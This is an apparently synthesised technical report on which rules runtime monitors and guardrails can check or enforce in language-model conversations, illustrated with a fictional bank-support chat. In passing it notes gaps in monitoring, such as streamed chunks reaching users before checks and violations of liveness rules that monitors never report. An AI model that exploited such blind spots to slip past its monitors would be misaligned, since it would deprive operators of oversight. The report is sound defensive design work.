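# What Runtime Monitors of Language Model Conversations Can Enforce

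## Conversations as sequences of events, and eight example rules

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science concerned with checking programs while they run. A separate program, the monitor, follows each step the first program takes and raises an alarm when a rule is broken. Engineers have long used monitors on safety-critical systems and business processes, and researchers now apply them to conversations between people and large language models, the programs behind chatbots. This raises the questions of which rules about a conversation a monitor can check and which it can also enforce.

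Suppose a bank runs its customer support on such a model, and the assistant must not read out account balances to strangers. Companies already put checks called guardrails around chat models. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that common guardrails, including the rule language AgentSpec and the message classifier Llama Guard, judge the current call or prompt and not the earlier conversation. But the bank's rule depends on the order of events, because the same reply stating a balance is fine after the customer has passed an identity check and a breach before it.

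### Where a guardrail sits

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five stages at which a system can run checks, called rails. Input rails check the user's message before it reaches the model. Retrieval rails filter the documents that the system fetches for the model, and dialog rails steer the conversation across turns. Execution rails check calls to outside tools, and output rails check the model's answer before it reaches the user. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, input and output rails can allow, alter or reject the text.

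A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a request to pay a refund. It should have its own check because some actions cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that nobody can retract a payment once it commits. Checks on messages do not always cover tool calls. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents (models that can call tools), input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

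The candidate reply is the text the model has produced, and the released reply is the text the customer has received. A system that waits for the complete answer can check it before releasing it, but many systems stream the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, a developer can switch on streaming with output rails (checks on the model's reply). The toolkit then collects 200 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time and, by default, sends each chunk to the customer before checking it. If a check fails, the stream stops with an error, but the customer keeps whatever has already arrived. Another setting runs the checks first, which delays every chunk. OpenAI's guardrails library has the safer default. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, it shows nothing until all checks have finished, unless the developer asks for streaming.

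Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, calls the line between candidate and released text the "release boundary". An output guard has to decide whether text breaks the policy and intervene before that text crosses the boundary. A guard that recognises a forbidden pattern just after sending the chunk that completes it is correct but too late to block the pattern. Frost's design withholds the completing chunk. If a sixteen-digit card number were split into four equal chunks, the customer would get the first twelve digits but not the last four. That is enough for a rule against full card numbers, but not for a rule against partial ones.

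The end of the session also matters, although none of NVIDIA's five stages corresponds to it. Some rules require something to happen at some point in the chat, and it can no longer happen once the customer closes the window.

### From messages to a trace

These moments can go into one ordered list of events. An event is one thing that happens, such as a message arriving, a tool returning a result, or a reply going out. The monitor records each event as a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about that point of the conversation, such as "identity verified". *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), defines events this way. The events in order form a trace, *A*₁*A*₂*A*₃…, where *A*ᵢ is the set of propositions true at position *i*. The part seen so far is a prefix.

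A labeler has to attach propositions to chat messages. It may be a pattern matcher, a classifier or another language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it as a function from the whole history of inputs and outputs to the set of propositions that hold now. The labeler often needs that history because the meaning of a message can depend on earlier ones. For example, "Yes, delete that" withdraws consent for a phone number only if the previous reply asked about a phone number. Labelers also make mistakes, which the example below ignores.

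A property is a rule defined as the set of traces that obey it. A monitor reads the trace event by event and reports after each one whether the property is violated, satisfied or undecided. Alamdari and colleagues use "violated" to mean that no continuation of the conversation could still obey the rule. A gate is a monitor that checks a message before it is sent and can block or replace it.

The table below shows a six-turn chat at the imaginary bank. A turn is one customer message plus everything up to the assistant's reply. Positions are numbered across the whole conversation, and the propositions true at each position are in braces. The table omits balance lookups and refund payments because no rule below depends on them.

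| Turn | What happens | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for her balance. The assistant says that it is an AI and asks for her passcode. | 1 { }, 2 {says AI} |
| 2 | She types the passcode, the identity check succeeds, and the reply states the balance. | 3 { }, 4 {verified}, 5 {balance} |
| 3 | She complains about a duplicate fee. The reply promises a refund of 120 euros. | 6 {complaint}, 7 {promise 120} |
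| 4 | She withdraws consent for the use of her phone number. The reply says only that the bank has noted her wish. | 8 {withdraw phone}, 9 { } |
| 5 | She asks what became of the complaint. The reply gives a reference number and promises another 60 euros. | 10 { }, 11 {reference, promise 60} |
| 6 | She logs out, then asks for her balance again in the chat window, which is still open. The candidate reply states it. | 12 {logout}, 13 { }, 14 {balance}? |

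Position 14 has a question mark because it has not happened yet. The model has written a reply, and a gate has to work out what the trace would be if that reply were sent. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, includes this step in its definitions. The pre-reply prefix ends with the user's latest message, and the post-reply prefix adds the reply. The system holds the candidate reply in a private buffer, runs the monitor over the post-reply prefix and releases the reply only if it completes no forbidden pattern. It takes facts about the user's message from the pre-reply prefix alone, so a reply cannot change the record of what the user said.

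The designer of a monitor chooses how much goes into one event. Li and colleagues use one position per turn, while Alamdari and colleagues allow positions as small as a sentence. If the bank used whole turns, turn 2 would become a single position with both "verified" and "balance" true. The trace would no longer record which came first, and a rule about strangers and balances depends on that order.

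### Six operators for order in time

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known version, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its operators build larger statements from smaller ones, and each statement is true or false at a given position *i* of a trace. Below, *p* and *q* stand for any such statements.

| Operator | True at position *i* when | In a conversation |
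|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds at *i* and at every later position | From here on, no reply contains a full card number. |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds at *i* or at some later position | The complaint gets a reference number sooner or later. |
| next *p* | *p* holds at position *i* + 1 | The very next event is an apology. |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and *p* holds from *i* up to but not including *j* | The assistant talks only about the login until the customer has logged in. |
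| once *p* | *p* holds at *i* or at some earlier position | The customer has complained at some point in this chat. |
| *p* since *q* | *q* holds at some position *j* ≤ *i*, and *p* holds at every position after *j* up to *i* | The customer has not logged out since the identity check. |

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English. One of Alamdari and colleagues' example rules for a shop is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed". In everyday English, the shop follows this rule even if a customer never pays and never gets a parcel. But the formula "not ship until paid" is false in that case, because it requires that payment eventually happen. A variant called weak until drops this requirement, and it is usually the one people mean.

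"Once" and "since" depend only on the present and the past, the only information available when a gate must decide. Bollig also defines bounded versions of the operators. "Eventually *p* within *D* steps" is shorthand for *p* holding now or at one of the next *D* positions.

### The eight rules

The bank wants its assistant to obey the following.

- **R1.** The assistant states no account balance before the customer has verified their identity, and none after a logout until they verify it again.
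- **R2.** No reply contains a full card number.
- **R3.** Once the user withdraws consent for a data item, the assistant never mentions that item.
- **R4.** The refunds that the assistant promises in a session total at most 200 euros.
- **R5.** Every complaint eventually gets a reference number.
- **R6.** Every complaint gets a reference number within three assistant replies.
- **R7.** At some point the assistant says that it is an AI.
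- **R8.** Answers do not depend on the customer's stated nationality.

One formula covers both halves of R1: *always (balance → (not logout since verified))*, where the arrow means "implies". Whenever a reply states a balance, there must be an earlier identity check with no logout in between. Position 5 passes because of the check at position 4. Position 14 would fail because the logout at position 12 comes after the only earlier check.

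R2 is *always not card number*, and R7 is *eventually says AI*. R3 needs a separate formula for each data item, such as *always (withdraw phone → always not mention phone)* for the phone number. "Mention" counts only the assistant's replies, so the customer may give her own number. Under R1, a customer who logs in again can get her balance again, but R3 as worded doesn't let a customer reverse her withdrawal of the phone number. A real bank would probably want to fix that.

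R5 becomes *always (complaint → eventually reference)*. This formula is true even if a customer makes two complaints and then gets only one reference number. To require a number for each complaint, the propositions must record which complaint a number belongs to, just as the consent propositions record the data item.

The right step bound for R6 depends on what counts as an event. In the table, the complaint is at position 6 and the reference number is at position 11, five steps later. The chat still obeys R6, because position 11 is only the third reply counting from the complaint, but "eventually within three steps" would wrongly report a breach. With one position per turn, the right bound would be two steps, since the first of the three replies falls in the same turn as the complaint. Anyone who copies such a formula from one system to another has to check what a step is.

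R4 and R8 are stated only in words for now, because the six operators cannot add up euros or compare one customer's answers with another's. The promises in the table total 180 euros. Another 30 euros would break R4, even though 30 euros is the smallest promise. R8 does not apply here because this customer never states a nationality.

### Detecting a violation, preventing it, proving it impossible

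At position 14, the candidate reply would give the balance to whoever is now sitting at the open window. If the bank's monitor reads only released replies, it raises an alarm after that person has read the figure. This is detection, which is still useful because the bank can close the session, warn the customer and look for the fault. The same monitor can also run over stored logs the next morning, which Alamdari and colleagues call log auditing.

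Prevention, or enforcement, requires a gate that reaches its verdict before the text crosses the release boundary. There must also be an acceptable alternative to releasing the text. In this case, the gate can simply ask for the passcode again. Alamdari and colleagues define an intervening monitor as a program that may change the model's input or output so long as the change does not make a predicted violation more likely. A monitor can meet that definition and still let violations through.

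Verification in advance gives a stronger guarantee than monitoring. In model checking, its standard form, engineers describe the system by a mathematical model, and an algorithm checks that the property holds on every execution of that model, including conversations that no customer will ever have. A monitor checks only the conversations it is run on. If it raises no alarm on R1 for a year, it has found no violation in that year's chats, but the next chat could still violate R1.

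Formal verification requires a mathematical model of the system, which is hard to produce for a language model. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that formally verifying a language model before deployment is impractical because its behaviour is random, its internal reasoning is opaque and its makers keep updating it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reaches the same conclusion about whole systems that contain a language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement to proof before deployment.

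Proofs are possible for smaller pieces. *CaMeLoT* (2026) verifies an agent's plan for a task against temporal rules before the agent carries it out. This requires a plan, which an open-ended support chat does not have. Frost proved that, for a small class of text patterns, one monitor makes the same decision at every chunk as a scanner that rereads the whole text each time, however the text is divided. The theorem holds regardless of what the language model writes.

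For R1, the bank could similarly prove that the program that looks up balances refuses every request from a session without a valid login. No real balance would then reach the model before the customer logs in. But the model could still make up a balance, and a reply that stated it would break R1 as worded, so the bank still needs the gate for that case.

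## Which rules a finite transcript can settle

A monitor has to judge a conversation that is still going on, which is no obstacle for some rules. If a reply contains a full card number, the chat has broken R2, and no later message can change that. R5 is harder to judge because a complaint without a reference number may still get one in any later reply.

Researchers in runtime verification therefore sort rules by what a prefix can establish. Their standard definitions use infinite traces, which looks odd for a support chat. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend this convention by arguing that a system's behaviour continues and only the observation of it is finite. For the bank, this means that another message can always arrive. If nothing more happens in a chat, its trace continues forever with empty events. This describes an open chat window fairly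 well but a closed session poorly, so endings need separate treatment.

### Good and bad prefixes

A partial conversation is a bad prefix for a rule if every continuation breaks the rule, and a good prefix if every continuation obeys it. Many partial conversations are neither.

Three classes of rule follow from this.

- A **safety property** is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix.
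- A **co-safety property**, which some authors call a guarantee property, is a rule for which every obedient trace has a good prefix.
- A **liveness property** is a rule that has no bad prefixes at all, so any partial conversation can still go on to obey it.

In 1977, before the formal definitions appeared, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described safety as nothing bad happening and liveness as something good eventually happening.

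R1, R2 and R3 are safety properties. Each is violated at a particular reply, which states a balance, prints a card number or mentions the phone number, and the prefix ending with that reply is bad. R4 is also a safety property if a promise counts permanently once the assistant has made it. If the assistant could take promises back and the bank counted only those left at the end, a prefix with a running total of 230 euros would not be bad, because a later message could bring the total down to 170.

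R7 is a co-safety property because the reply in which the assistant says it is an AI completes a good prefix. It is also a liveness property because a chat without such a reply can still get one. R5 is a liveness property but not a co-safety property.

The only rule that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that allows every trace. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, and no trace can violate a safety property without bad prefixes.

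### Splitting a rule in two

Many rules belong to neither class. Suppose the bank had asked that the assistant state no balance until the customer has verified their identity, and that the customer eventually do so. The formula is *not balance until verified*, with the strict "until" that requires verification to happen.

A chat can break this rule in two ways. The assistant may state a balance before the customer verifies, which leaves a bad prefix, so the rule is not a liveness property. Or the customer may never verify. No prefix of that chat is bad, because she could always have typed the passcode one message later, so the rule is not a safety property either.

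Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace obeys a rule exactly when it obeys both parts. Here the safety part is "no balance before verification", which is the weak until, and the liveness part is "eventually verified".

The general proof is short. Take any rule *P*.

1. Let *S* be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for *P*. This is a safety property, because a trace outside *S* has a prefix that is bad for *P*, and every continuation of that prefix is outside *S* as well.
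2. Let *L* be the set of traces that either obey *P* or have a bad prefix for *P*. This is a liveness property. A prefix that is not bad has some continuation that obeys *P*, and every continuation of a bad prefix is in *L* automatically.
3. A trace that is in both *S* and *L* has no bad prefix, so it can only be in *L* because it obeys *P*. Conversely, a trace that obeys *P* is in both sets.

Amjad and colleagues reach the same split by working with complements, and they confirmed it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

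For the balance rule, this recipe gives a liveness half that is slightly weaker than "eventually verified", because it also allows chats in which a balance came too early. The difference doesn't matter, since those chats fail the safety half anyway. For rules given as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to obtain the decomposition mechanically from the machine's structure.

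The bank's actual R1 sensibly contains only the safety half, because the assistant cannot make a customer type a passcode, and someone who only wants the opening hours has no reason to verify anything. Splitting any rule that contains "until" is worthwhile, because people often write the liveness half without meaning to.

### Three verdicts

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined the standard verdicts for runtime verification. Their logic has the same formulas as linear temporal logic, but gives each formula one of three values on a prefix: "satisfied" if the prefix is good, "violated" if it is bad, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig proves that no further observation can change the first two verdicts.

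*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018) gives two requirements behind this definition. Impartiality means the monitor gives no final verdict while two continuations would still lead to different answers. Anticipation means it gives the final verdict as soon as all continuations would lead to the same answer, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

With anticipation, a customer's message alone can cause a violation. Suppose the bank adds a rule that the assistant must at some point read the customer's phone number back to her for confirmation, but she withdraws consent for the number before it does. R3 now forbids any mention of the number and the new rule still requires one, so the assistant can no longer obey both. The combined rule is violated at the moment of withdrawal, before the assistant replies.

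Two separate monitors would not report this. The verdict on R3 is undecided because the assistant has not mentioned the number, and the verdict on the new rule is undecided because, taken alone, that rule could still be satisfied. Amjad and colleagues discuss the same effect with the formula "eventually *a* or eventually not *a*", which is true before the first event although neither part is settled. The three-valued verdicts on a combined rule's parts are not enough to compute the verdict on the whole rule. A bank that runs one monitor per rule will therefore discover conflicts between its rules later than it could have, perhaps only when the assistant breaks one.

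### A rule that never gets a verdict

R5 requires that every complaint eventually gets a reference number. A short proof shows that no prefix of a chat determines whether the chat satisfies this rule.

After any prefix, such as the bank chat up to position 11, the chat can still obey or break R5. It obeys R5 if the next reply gives a reference number and nothing happens after that, because every complaint then has a reference number after it. It breaks R5 if the customer instead makes a new complaint and nothing happens after that. So no prefix is good or bad, and the monitor reports "undecided" forever.

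The rule's wording lets one number serve two complaints, but the argument also holds if each complaint needs its own. Only finitely many numbers are missing, so a continuation can satisfy the rule by supplying them all.

Amjad and colleagues use the same pair of continuations for the rule that every request gets an acknowledgement, and they conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it. Their conclusion is right for final verdicts, but too strong if the bank can accept provisional ones or can see when the chat ends.

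### Monitorability

In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given prefix if some finite continuation of that prefix would settle it. Later authors extended this to a definition for properties alone in two ways. According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019), the more common version requires a settling continuation after every prefix, although Pnueli and Zaks seem to have meant that one prefix is enough. This report uses the more common version. Bauer and his co-authors call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation of it would settle the property, so a property is monitorable when it has no ugly prefixes. R5 is not monitorable, because all of its prefixes are ugly.

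All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. For a safety property, if a prefix has a continuation that breaks the rule, that continuation contains a bad prefix, and the monitor reaches "violated" there. If no continuation breaks the rule, the prefix is already good. The same argument works for co-safety properties, with satisfaction and violation swapped.

Whether a rule is a liveness property doesn't determine whether it is monitorable. R7 and R5 are both liveness properties, but a monitor can settle R7 and can never reach a final verdict on R5. In the example chat, the monitor reports "satisfied" for R7 at position 2, when the assistant says that it is an AI. The common shorthand that monitors can check safety but not liveness is therefore inaccurate, although the classic definition that Aceto and colleagues report does equate the monitorable properties with some form of safety.

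No monitor can report a final violation of a liveness property, because such a property has no bad prefixes. The bank presumably wants R7 monitored to catch an assistant that fails to disclose what it is. A monitor for R7 as worded can confirm a disclosure, but it can never report a failure to disclose.

In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this distinction to sort monitorable rules into three groups: those for which a monitor can only reach the verdict "satisfied", those for which it can only reach "violated", and those for which it can reach either. R7 is in the first group. R2 is in the second, because however many clean replies have gone out, the next one might contain a card number. The rule *not balance until verified* is in the third.

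The classification is partly meant to save programmers from writing code to handle verdicts that cannot occur. It also catches mistakes in formulas. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who accidentally puts an "always" in front of a rule that could have been satisfied or violated, producing a formula that can only be violated. Checking only for monitorability would not reveal the mistake, because both formulas are monitorable.

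Chen and colleagues also ran their tool, Monic, on 97 formulas from a standard collection of specification patterns by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues. It classed 55 as monitorable and 42 as not. Of the monitorable formulas, 40 could only be violated, 6 could only be satisfied, and 9 could be either. So reasonable-looking rules fairly often have R5's problem, at least after some prefixes. On one formula, the tool's result differed from an earlier classification by Bauer and his co-authors, who had inspected the monitors by hand. Chen and colleagues rechecked that monitor and concluded that the tool was right. Since inspection by hand can lead to such errors, a bank with a few dozen rules should probably not rely on it to classify them.

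### Degrees of monitorability

Aceto and colleagues argue that monitorability is a matter of degree, with more rules counting as monitorable when the monitor has to guarantee less. The only guarantee they require at every level is soundness, which means that the monitor's final verdicts are correct. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that always reports "undecided" is sound for every rule. The table lists their levels from weakest to strongest, with examples from the bank.

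| Level | What a sound monitor can guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | It never gives a wrong final verdict. | R5 |
| Informative | It reaches a final verdict on at least one trace. | The first reply says that the assistant is an AI, or else R5 holds. |
| Persistently informative | After every prefix, a final verdict is still possible. | R2 and R7 both hold. |
| Partially complete | It reports every violation, or it reports every satisfaction. | R2 (violations), R7 (satisfactions) |
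| Complete | It reports every violation and every satisfaction. | The second event of the chat is a reply that says the assistant is an AI. |

The monitor may reach a verdict on the "informative" example early. If the first reply discloses that the assistant is an AI, the rule is satisfied. Otherwise, the verdict depends entirely on R5, and the monitor might as well stop. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, designed a monitor that reports when it can no longer reach a final verdict, then switches itself off to avoid wasting resources. They see this as a reason not to reject a rule just because it fails the usual test for monitorability.

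R2 and R7 together show how weak the common definition of monitorability is. A card number can appear after any prefix, so a final "violated" is always possible and the pair counts as monitorable. But a chat can also break the pair by never disclosing that the assistant is an AI, and the monitor will not detect that. Only partial completeness rules out such misses, so it is the level that matters for a bank that wants alarms. Aceto and colleagues show that the rules whose violations a monitor can always report are exactly the safety properties.

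For rules below the complete level, a monitor may never reach a verdict. If the assistant never prints a card number, the monitor for R2 stays undecided for the whole chat. For a safety rule like R2, ending without a verdict is the normal good outcome.

The complete level depends on the convention that a chat never ends. Aceto and colleagues prove that if chats may stop at any moment without the monitor detecting it, the only rules left at this level are the one that allows everything and the one that allows nothing. A complete monitor would need to give a verdict even on the empty conversation, since that may be the whole chat. Because verdicts are final, this one would also apply to every conversation that could follow.

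### Combining rules

If two rules are monitorable, then so are their negations, their conjunction ("both hold") and their disjunction ("at least one holds"). Amjad and colleagues prove this for conjunction. After any prefix, some continuation settles the first rule, because that rule is monitorable. If the first rule is violated, so is the conjunction. If it is satisfied, it stays satisfied, and a further continuation settles the second rule and therefore the conjunction. Negation swaps "satisfied" and "violated", and disjunction follows from the other two. So the bank can combine R1, R2, R3, R4, R6 and R7 into one large monitorable rule.

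The result holds only for finitely many rules. R5 never gets a verdict, even though it is the conjunction of infinitely many monitorable rules. The nth rule requires that the nth complaint, if there is one, eventually gets a reference number. It is monitorable because, after any prefix, the customer could make enough complaints to reach the nth, and the assistant could then give that complaint a number, which would settle the rule as satisfied.

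In practice, this suggests starting a small monitor for each complaint as it arrives. In the example chat, the monitor for the complaint at position 6 reports "satisfied" at position 11 and can shut down. These monitors can never report "violated", so they give the bank a list of closed complaints and a list of open ones, but cannot alert it to a violation.

Two rules can each meet the weaker notion, which requires only one settling prefix, when their combination does not. An example is the rule from the table, "the first reply says that the assistant is an AI, or else R5 holds", combined with the rule "the first reply does not say so, or else R5 holds". Each rule has a possible first reply that settles it, but a chat obeys both rules exactly when it obeys R5, which no prefix settles.

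A policy can be monitorable even when one of its rules is not. Suppose the bank joins R2 and R5 into one policy. R5 on its own is not monitorable, but the joint policy is, because after every prefix a reply with a card number would settle it as violated. Calling the joint policy monitorable is correct but misleading, since its monitor checks only for card numbers.

Ciccone and colleagues describe two approximations that reveal this. Every rule has a tightest safety property that contains it, and monitoring that property yields exactly the rule's "violated" verdicts. The largest co-safety property inside the rule yields exactly its "satisfied" verdicts. For the policy made of R2 and R5, the tightest safety property is R2. For R5 alone, the tightest safety property allows every trace, and the largest co-safety property contains no traces. The bank learns much more by working out both approximations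 for each rule than by asking whether its whole policy is monitorable.

### When the chat ends

Support chats end, and the operators need a slightly different reading for a finished chat. If *n* is the last position, "always *p*" means that *p* holds at every position up to *n*, and "eventually *p*" means that it holds at at least one of them. Position *n* has no successor, so "next *p*" is false there under the usual strong reading and true under a weak variant. Some formulas reduce to simpler conditions. For example, "always eventually *p*" requires *p* infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite one it requires only that *p* hold at position *n*.

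R5 becomes easy to check once a chat has finished. The chat obeys R5 exactly when a reference number comes at or after the last complaint. If the example session closed after position 13, it would obey R5, because the number at position 11 follows the only complaint. Aceto and colleagues note that every property is monitorable on finite traces if the monitor can observe the end.

The proviso is essential. If the monitor can't tell a finished chat from a pause, R5 stays undecided even though every chat is finite, because a further complaint or a further reference number may always be on its way. So the bank should make the end an event of its own. With a proposition "closed" in the trace, and nothing happening after it, the two open-ended duties turn into rules about the past:

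- R5 becomes *always (closed → not (not reference since complaint))*. When the session closes, there must be no complaint that has gone without a reference number ever since.
- R7 becomes *always (closed → once says AI)*. When the session closes, the assistant must have said at some point that it is an AI.

Both are safety properties, and the bad prefix ends with the closing event. The monitor can now raise the alarm that the bank wanted for R7, but only after the customer has left. This delay may be tolerable for R5, since the bank can still send the number by post. A violation of R7 is harder to make up for, because the customer may have spent half an hour believing that she was talking to a person.

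The source of the closing event is less clear. Customers usually leave without saying goodbye, and some return to the same window two days later. Logging out doesn't count as closing either, since the example customer logs out at position 12 and then asks for her balance. In most cases the bank will have to declare a session closed after a period of silence, such as thirty minutes.

This requires a clock because, as Bollig points out, a monitor driven only by events changes state only when an event arrives, so it cannot react to silence. He suggests timeout transitions or some other mechanism that responds to the passage of time. In the bank's case, a timer can add the "closed" event to the trace.

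The thirty-minute limit then becomes part of the rule. Suppose a customer complains, leaves, and gets her reference number when she returns two hours later. Her complaint did get a number, as R5 originally required. Under the version with a closing event, however, the session broke the rule at minute thirty, and the later number cannot change that verdict.

Splitting a customer's history into sessions also affects the other rules, though not all in the same direction. If each session is a new trace, R1 becomes stricter, because the new trace contains no identity check and the customer has to verify again. R4 becomes looser, since its limit of 200 euros applies per session and a customer can exceed it over several sessions. R3 is weakened the most. The new trace does not contain the withdrawal of consent, so the assistant could mention the phone number the next morning and the monitor would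 not report a violation. Because R3 says "never", it requires a trace that runs across all of a customer's sessions. That trace doesn't need an ending, because a monitor can report violations of a safety property without one. The bank can therefore keep one trace per customer for R3 and one per session for the rest.

The monitor can do without a closing event if the bank knows enough about its own system. Suppose the assistant can hand a chat over to a human employee and never writes in that chat again. If it hands over before it has said that it is an AI, no continuation that can really occur will satisfy R7, and the monitor can report a violation at once. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) call this approach assumption-based runtime verification. Their premise is that one almost always knows something about the system, for example from models engineers produced while designing it. Bollig,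 too, defines monitorability relative to a model of the system. In one of his examples, a monitor can give "eventually an error occurs" a final verdict of "violated" because, in the model, no error can follow a certain event. These verdicts depend on the assumptions about the system being true. If employees at the bank sometimes hand a chat back to the assistant, some of the reported violations of R7 will be wrong.

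### Provisional verdicts

While the session is open, the monitor can also give a provisional verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a version with four verdicts for this purpose. It keeps "satisfied" and "violated" as final verdicts and splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on what the finite-trace verdict would be if the chat ended at that point.

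In the example chat, the monitor reports R5 as "presumably satisfied" up to position 5, "presumably violated" from the complaint at position 6, and "presumably satisfied" again from position 11. Here, "presumably violated" means that a complaint is open. A supervisor at the bank who sees this verdict can step in, so a runtime monitor can be useful for R5.

Amjad and colleagues observe that the extra value adds nothing for safety and co-safety properties. An undecided safety property is always presumably satisfied, and an undecided co-safety property is always presumably violated.

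Amjad and colleagues also criticize what provisional verdicts mean. In their example, a light must be on infinitely often. A light that flashes on and off forever obeys this rule, but its provisional verdict flips with every flash because it depends only on the last state observed. R5 has the same weakness. An assistant that has promptly answered ninety-nine complaints gets "presumably violated" when the hundredth arrives, just like an assistant that has ignored all hundred. The provisional verdict is therefore useful for detecting that something is pending, but it is a poor measure of how well the assistant is doing. Aceto and colleagues make a related point about a four-valued definition of monitorability by Yliès Falcone and colleagues. It counts every property as monitorable, even those for which no sound monitor ever reaches a final verdict, so it guarantees only soundness.

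### What a deadline changes

R6 adds a limit of three assistant replies to the duty in R5, which makes it a safety property. In the example, the replies after the complaint are at positions 7, 9 and 11. If the reply at position 11 had contained no reference number, the prefix ending there would have been bad, and the monitor would have reported a final violation at that point, even without a closing event.

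The gain comes from changing what the rule means. A number in the fourth reply obeys R5 but breaks R6. The bank can't avoid this by choosing a generous limit, because "eventually" sets no limit, so whatever limit it picks, some chat will obey R5 and miss the limit. Bollig gives a similar example of a system in which an observer always learns of an error eventually, but for every number *D* there is a run in which this takes more than *D* steps. The bank should therefore base the limit on how long a customer ought to wait, and accept that R6 is a new rule rather than a technical version of R5.

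R6 is also weaker than R5 in one respect. Suppose a customer complains, gets one vague reply and leaves. The chat breaks R5 because the complaint never gets a number, but no prefix of the chat is bad for R6, which only forbids the third reply from going out without a number. If R6 required a number even when the chat ends early, it would no longer be a safety property, because a chat in which the assistant falls silent would break it without ever producing a bad prefix. It seems better to keep R6 in its checkable form, which catches slow answers in long chats, and add the closing rule for R5 to catch complaints left without a number in short ones.

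It also matters whether the deadline is counted in replies or in minutes. A limit in replies is easy to check, because each reply is an event. But the assistant can use up its three replies within seconds by sending "One moment, please" three times, or leave the customer waiting for an hour without using any. A limit in minutes is closer to what customers care about. It can be written as a condition on the past alone, such as "at no point may a complaint be more than ten minutes old without having been followed by a reference number." Bollig proves that every rule consisting of "always" followed by a timed condition on the past is monitorable. However, his logic evaluates rules only at events, so if nobody writes anything after the complaint, the monitor does not detect the missed deadline until the next event. A limit in minutes therefore needs a timer, as the closing event does. A gate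 may also have no reply to block when the ten minutes run out. Whether it could enforce R5 by holding back other messages instead is a question about enforcement.

The table below shows the seven rules side by side. R8 is missing because it compares different customers' conversations, so no single transcript can settle it. The last column assumes that nothing happens in a session after it closes.

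| Rule | Class | Final verdict possible while the chat is open | When it comes | What a closing event adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no balance without a valid identity check | Safety | Violated | At the first reply that states a balance without a valid check | Satisfied, if no violation occurred |
| R2: no full card number | Safety | Violated | At the first reply that contains one | Satisfied, if no violation occurred |
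| R3: no mention of a data item after consent is withdrawn | Safety | Violated | At the first mention after the withdrawal | Nothing, because the rule runs across sessions |
| R4: promised refunds of at most 200 euros | Safety | Violated | At the promise that takes the total above 200 euros | Satisfied, if no violation occurred |
| R5: every complaint eventually gets a reference number | Liveness | None | Never | Satisfied if no complaint is open, otherwise violated |
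| R6: a reference number within three replies | Safety | Violated | At the third reply after a complaint, if no number has come by then | Satisfied, if no violation occurred, even with a recent complaint still open |
| R7: the assistant says that it is an AI | Co-safety and liveness | Satisfied | At the first reply that says so | Violated, if no reply has said so |

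## Checking a rule turn by turn, and the memory it takes

A program could check R1 correctly by rereading the whole chat before every reply, but the stored transcript and the work per reply would grow with every message. Thati and Rosu (2005), who studied rules with time limits, argue that a procedure that must store the entire trace is not a monitoring procedure. A monitor should instead keep a small record, update it at each event and then discard the event. How small the record can be depends on the rule. Labeler errors would corrupt the record, so we assume for now that every proposition in the trace is correct.

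R2 needs no record, because whether a reply contains a full card number depends only on that reply. A guard on a streamed reply has to carry some digits from one chunk to the next, but it can drop them when the reply ends.

### One bit for the identity check

R1 allows a balance only while "not logout since verified" is true. Write *S*ᵢ for the truth value of that condition at position *i*, and let *S*₀ be false. Then

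*S*ᵢ = verifiedᵢ or (not logoutᵢ and *S*ᵢ₋₁).

The condition holds at position *i* if the identity check happens there, or if the condition held one step earlier and there is no logout at *i*. So the monitor needs only the current event and one bit recording whether the condition held at the previous step.

| Turn | Position | Event | *S* afterwards | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | The customer asks for her balance, and the assistant asks for the passcode | false | No balance stated |
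| 2 | 3 | She types the passcode | false | No balance stated |
| 2 | 4 | The identity check succeeds | true | No balance stated |
| 2 | 5 | The reply states the balance | true | Allowed |
| 3–5 | 6–11 | Complaint, promises, withdrawal of consent | true | No balance stated |
| 6 | 12 | She logs out | false | No balance stated |
| 6 | 13 | She asks for her balance again | false | No balance stated |
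| 6 | 14 | The candidate reply states the balance | false | Violated if the reply goes out |

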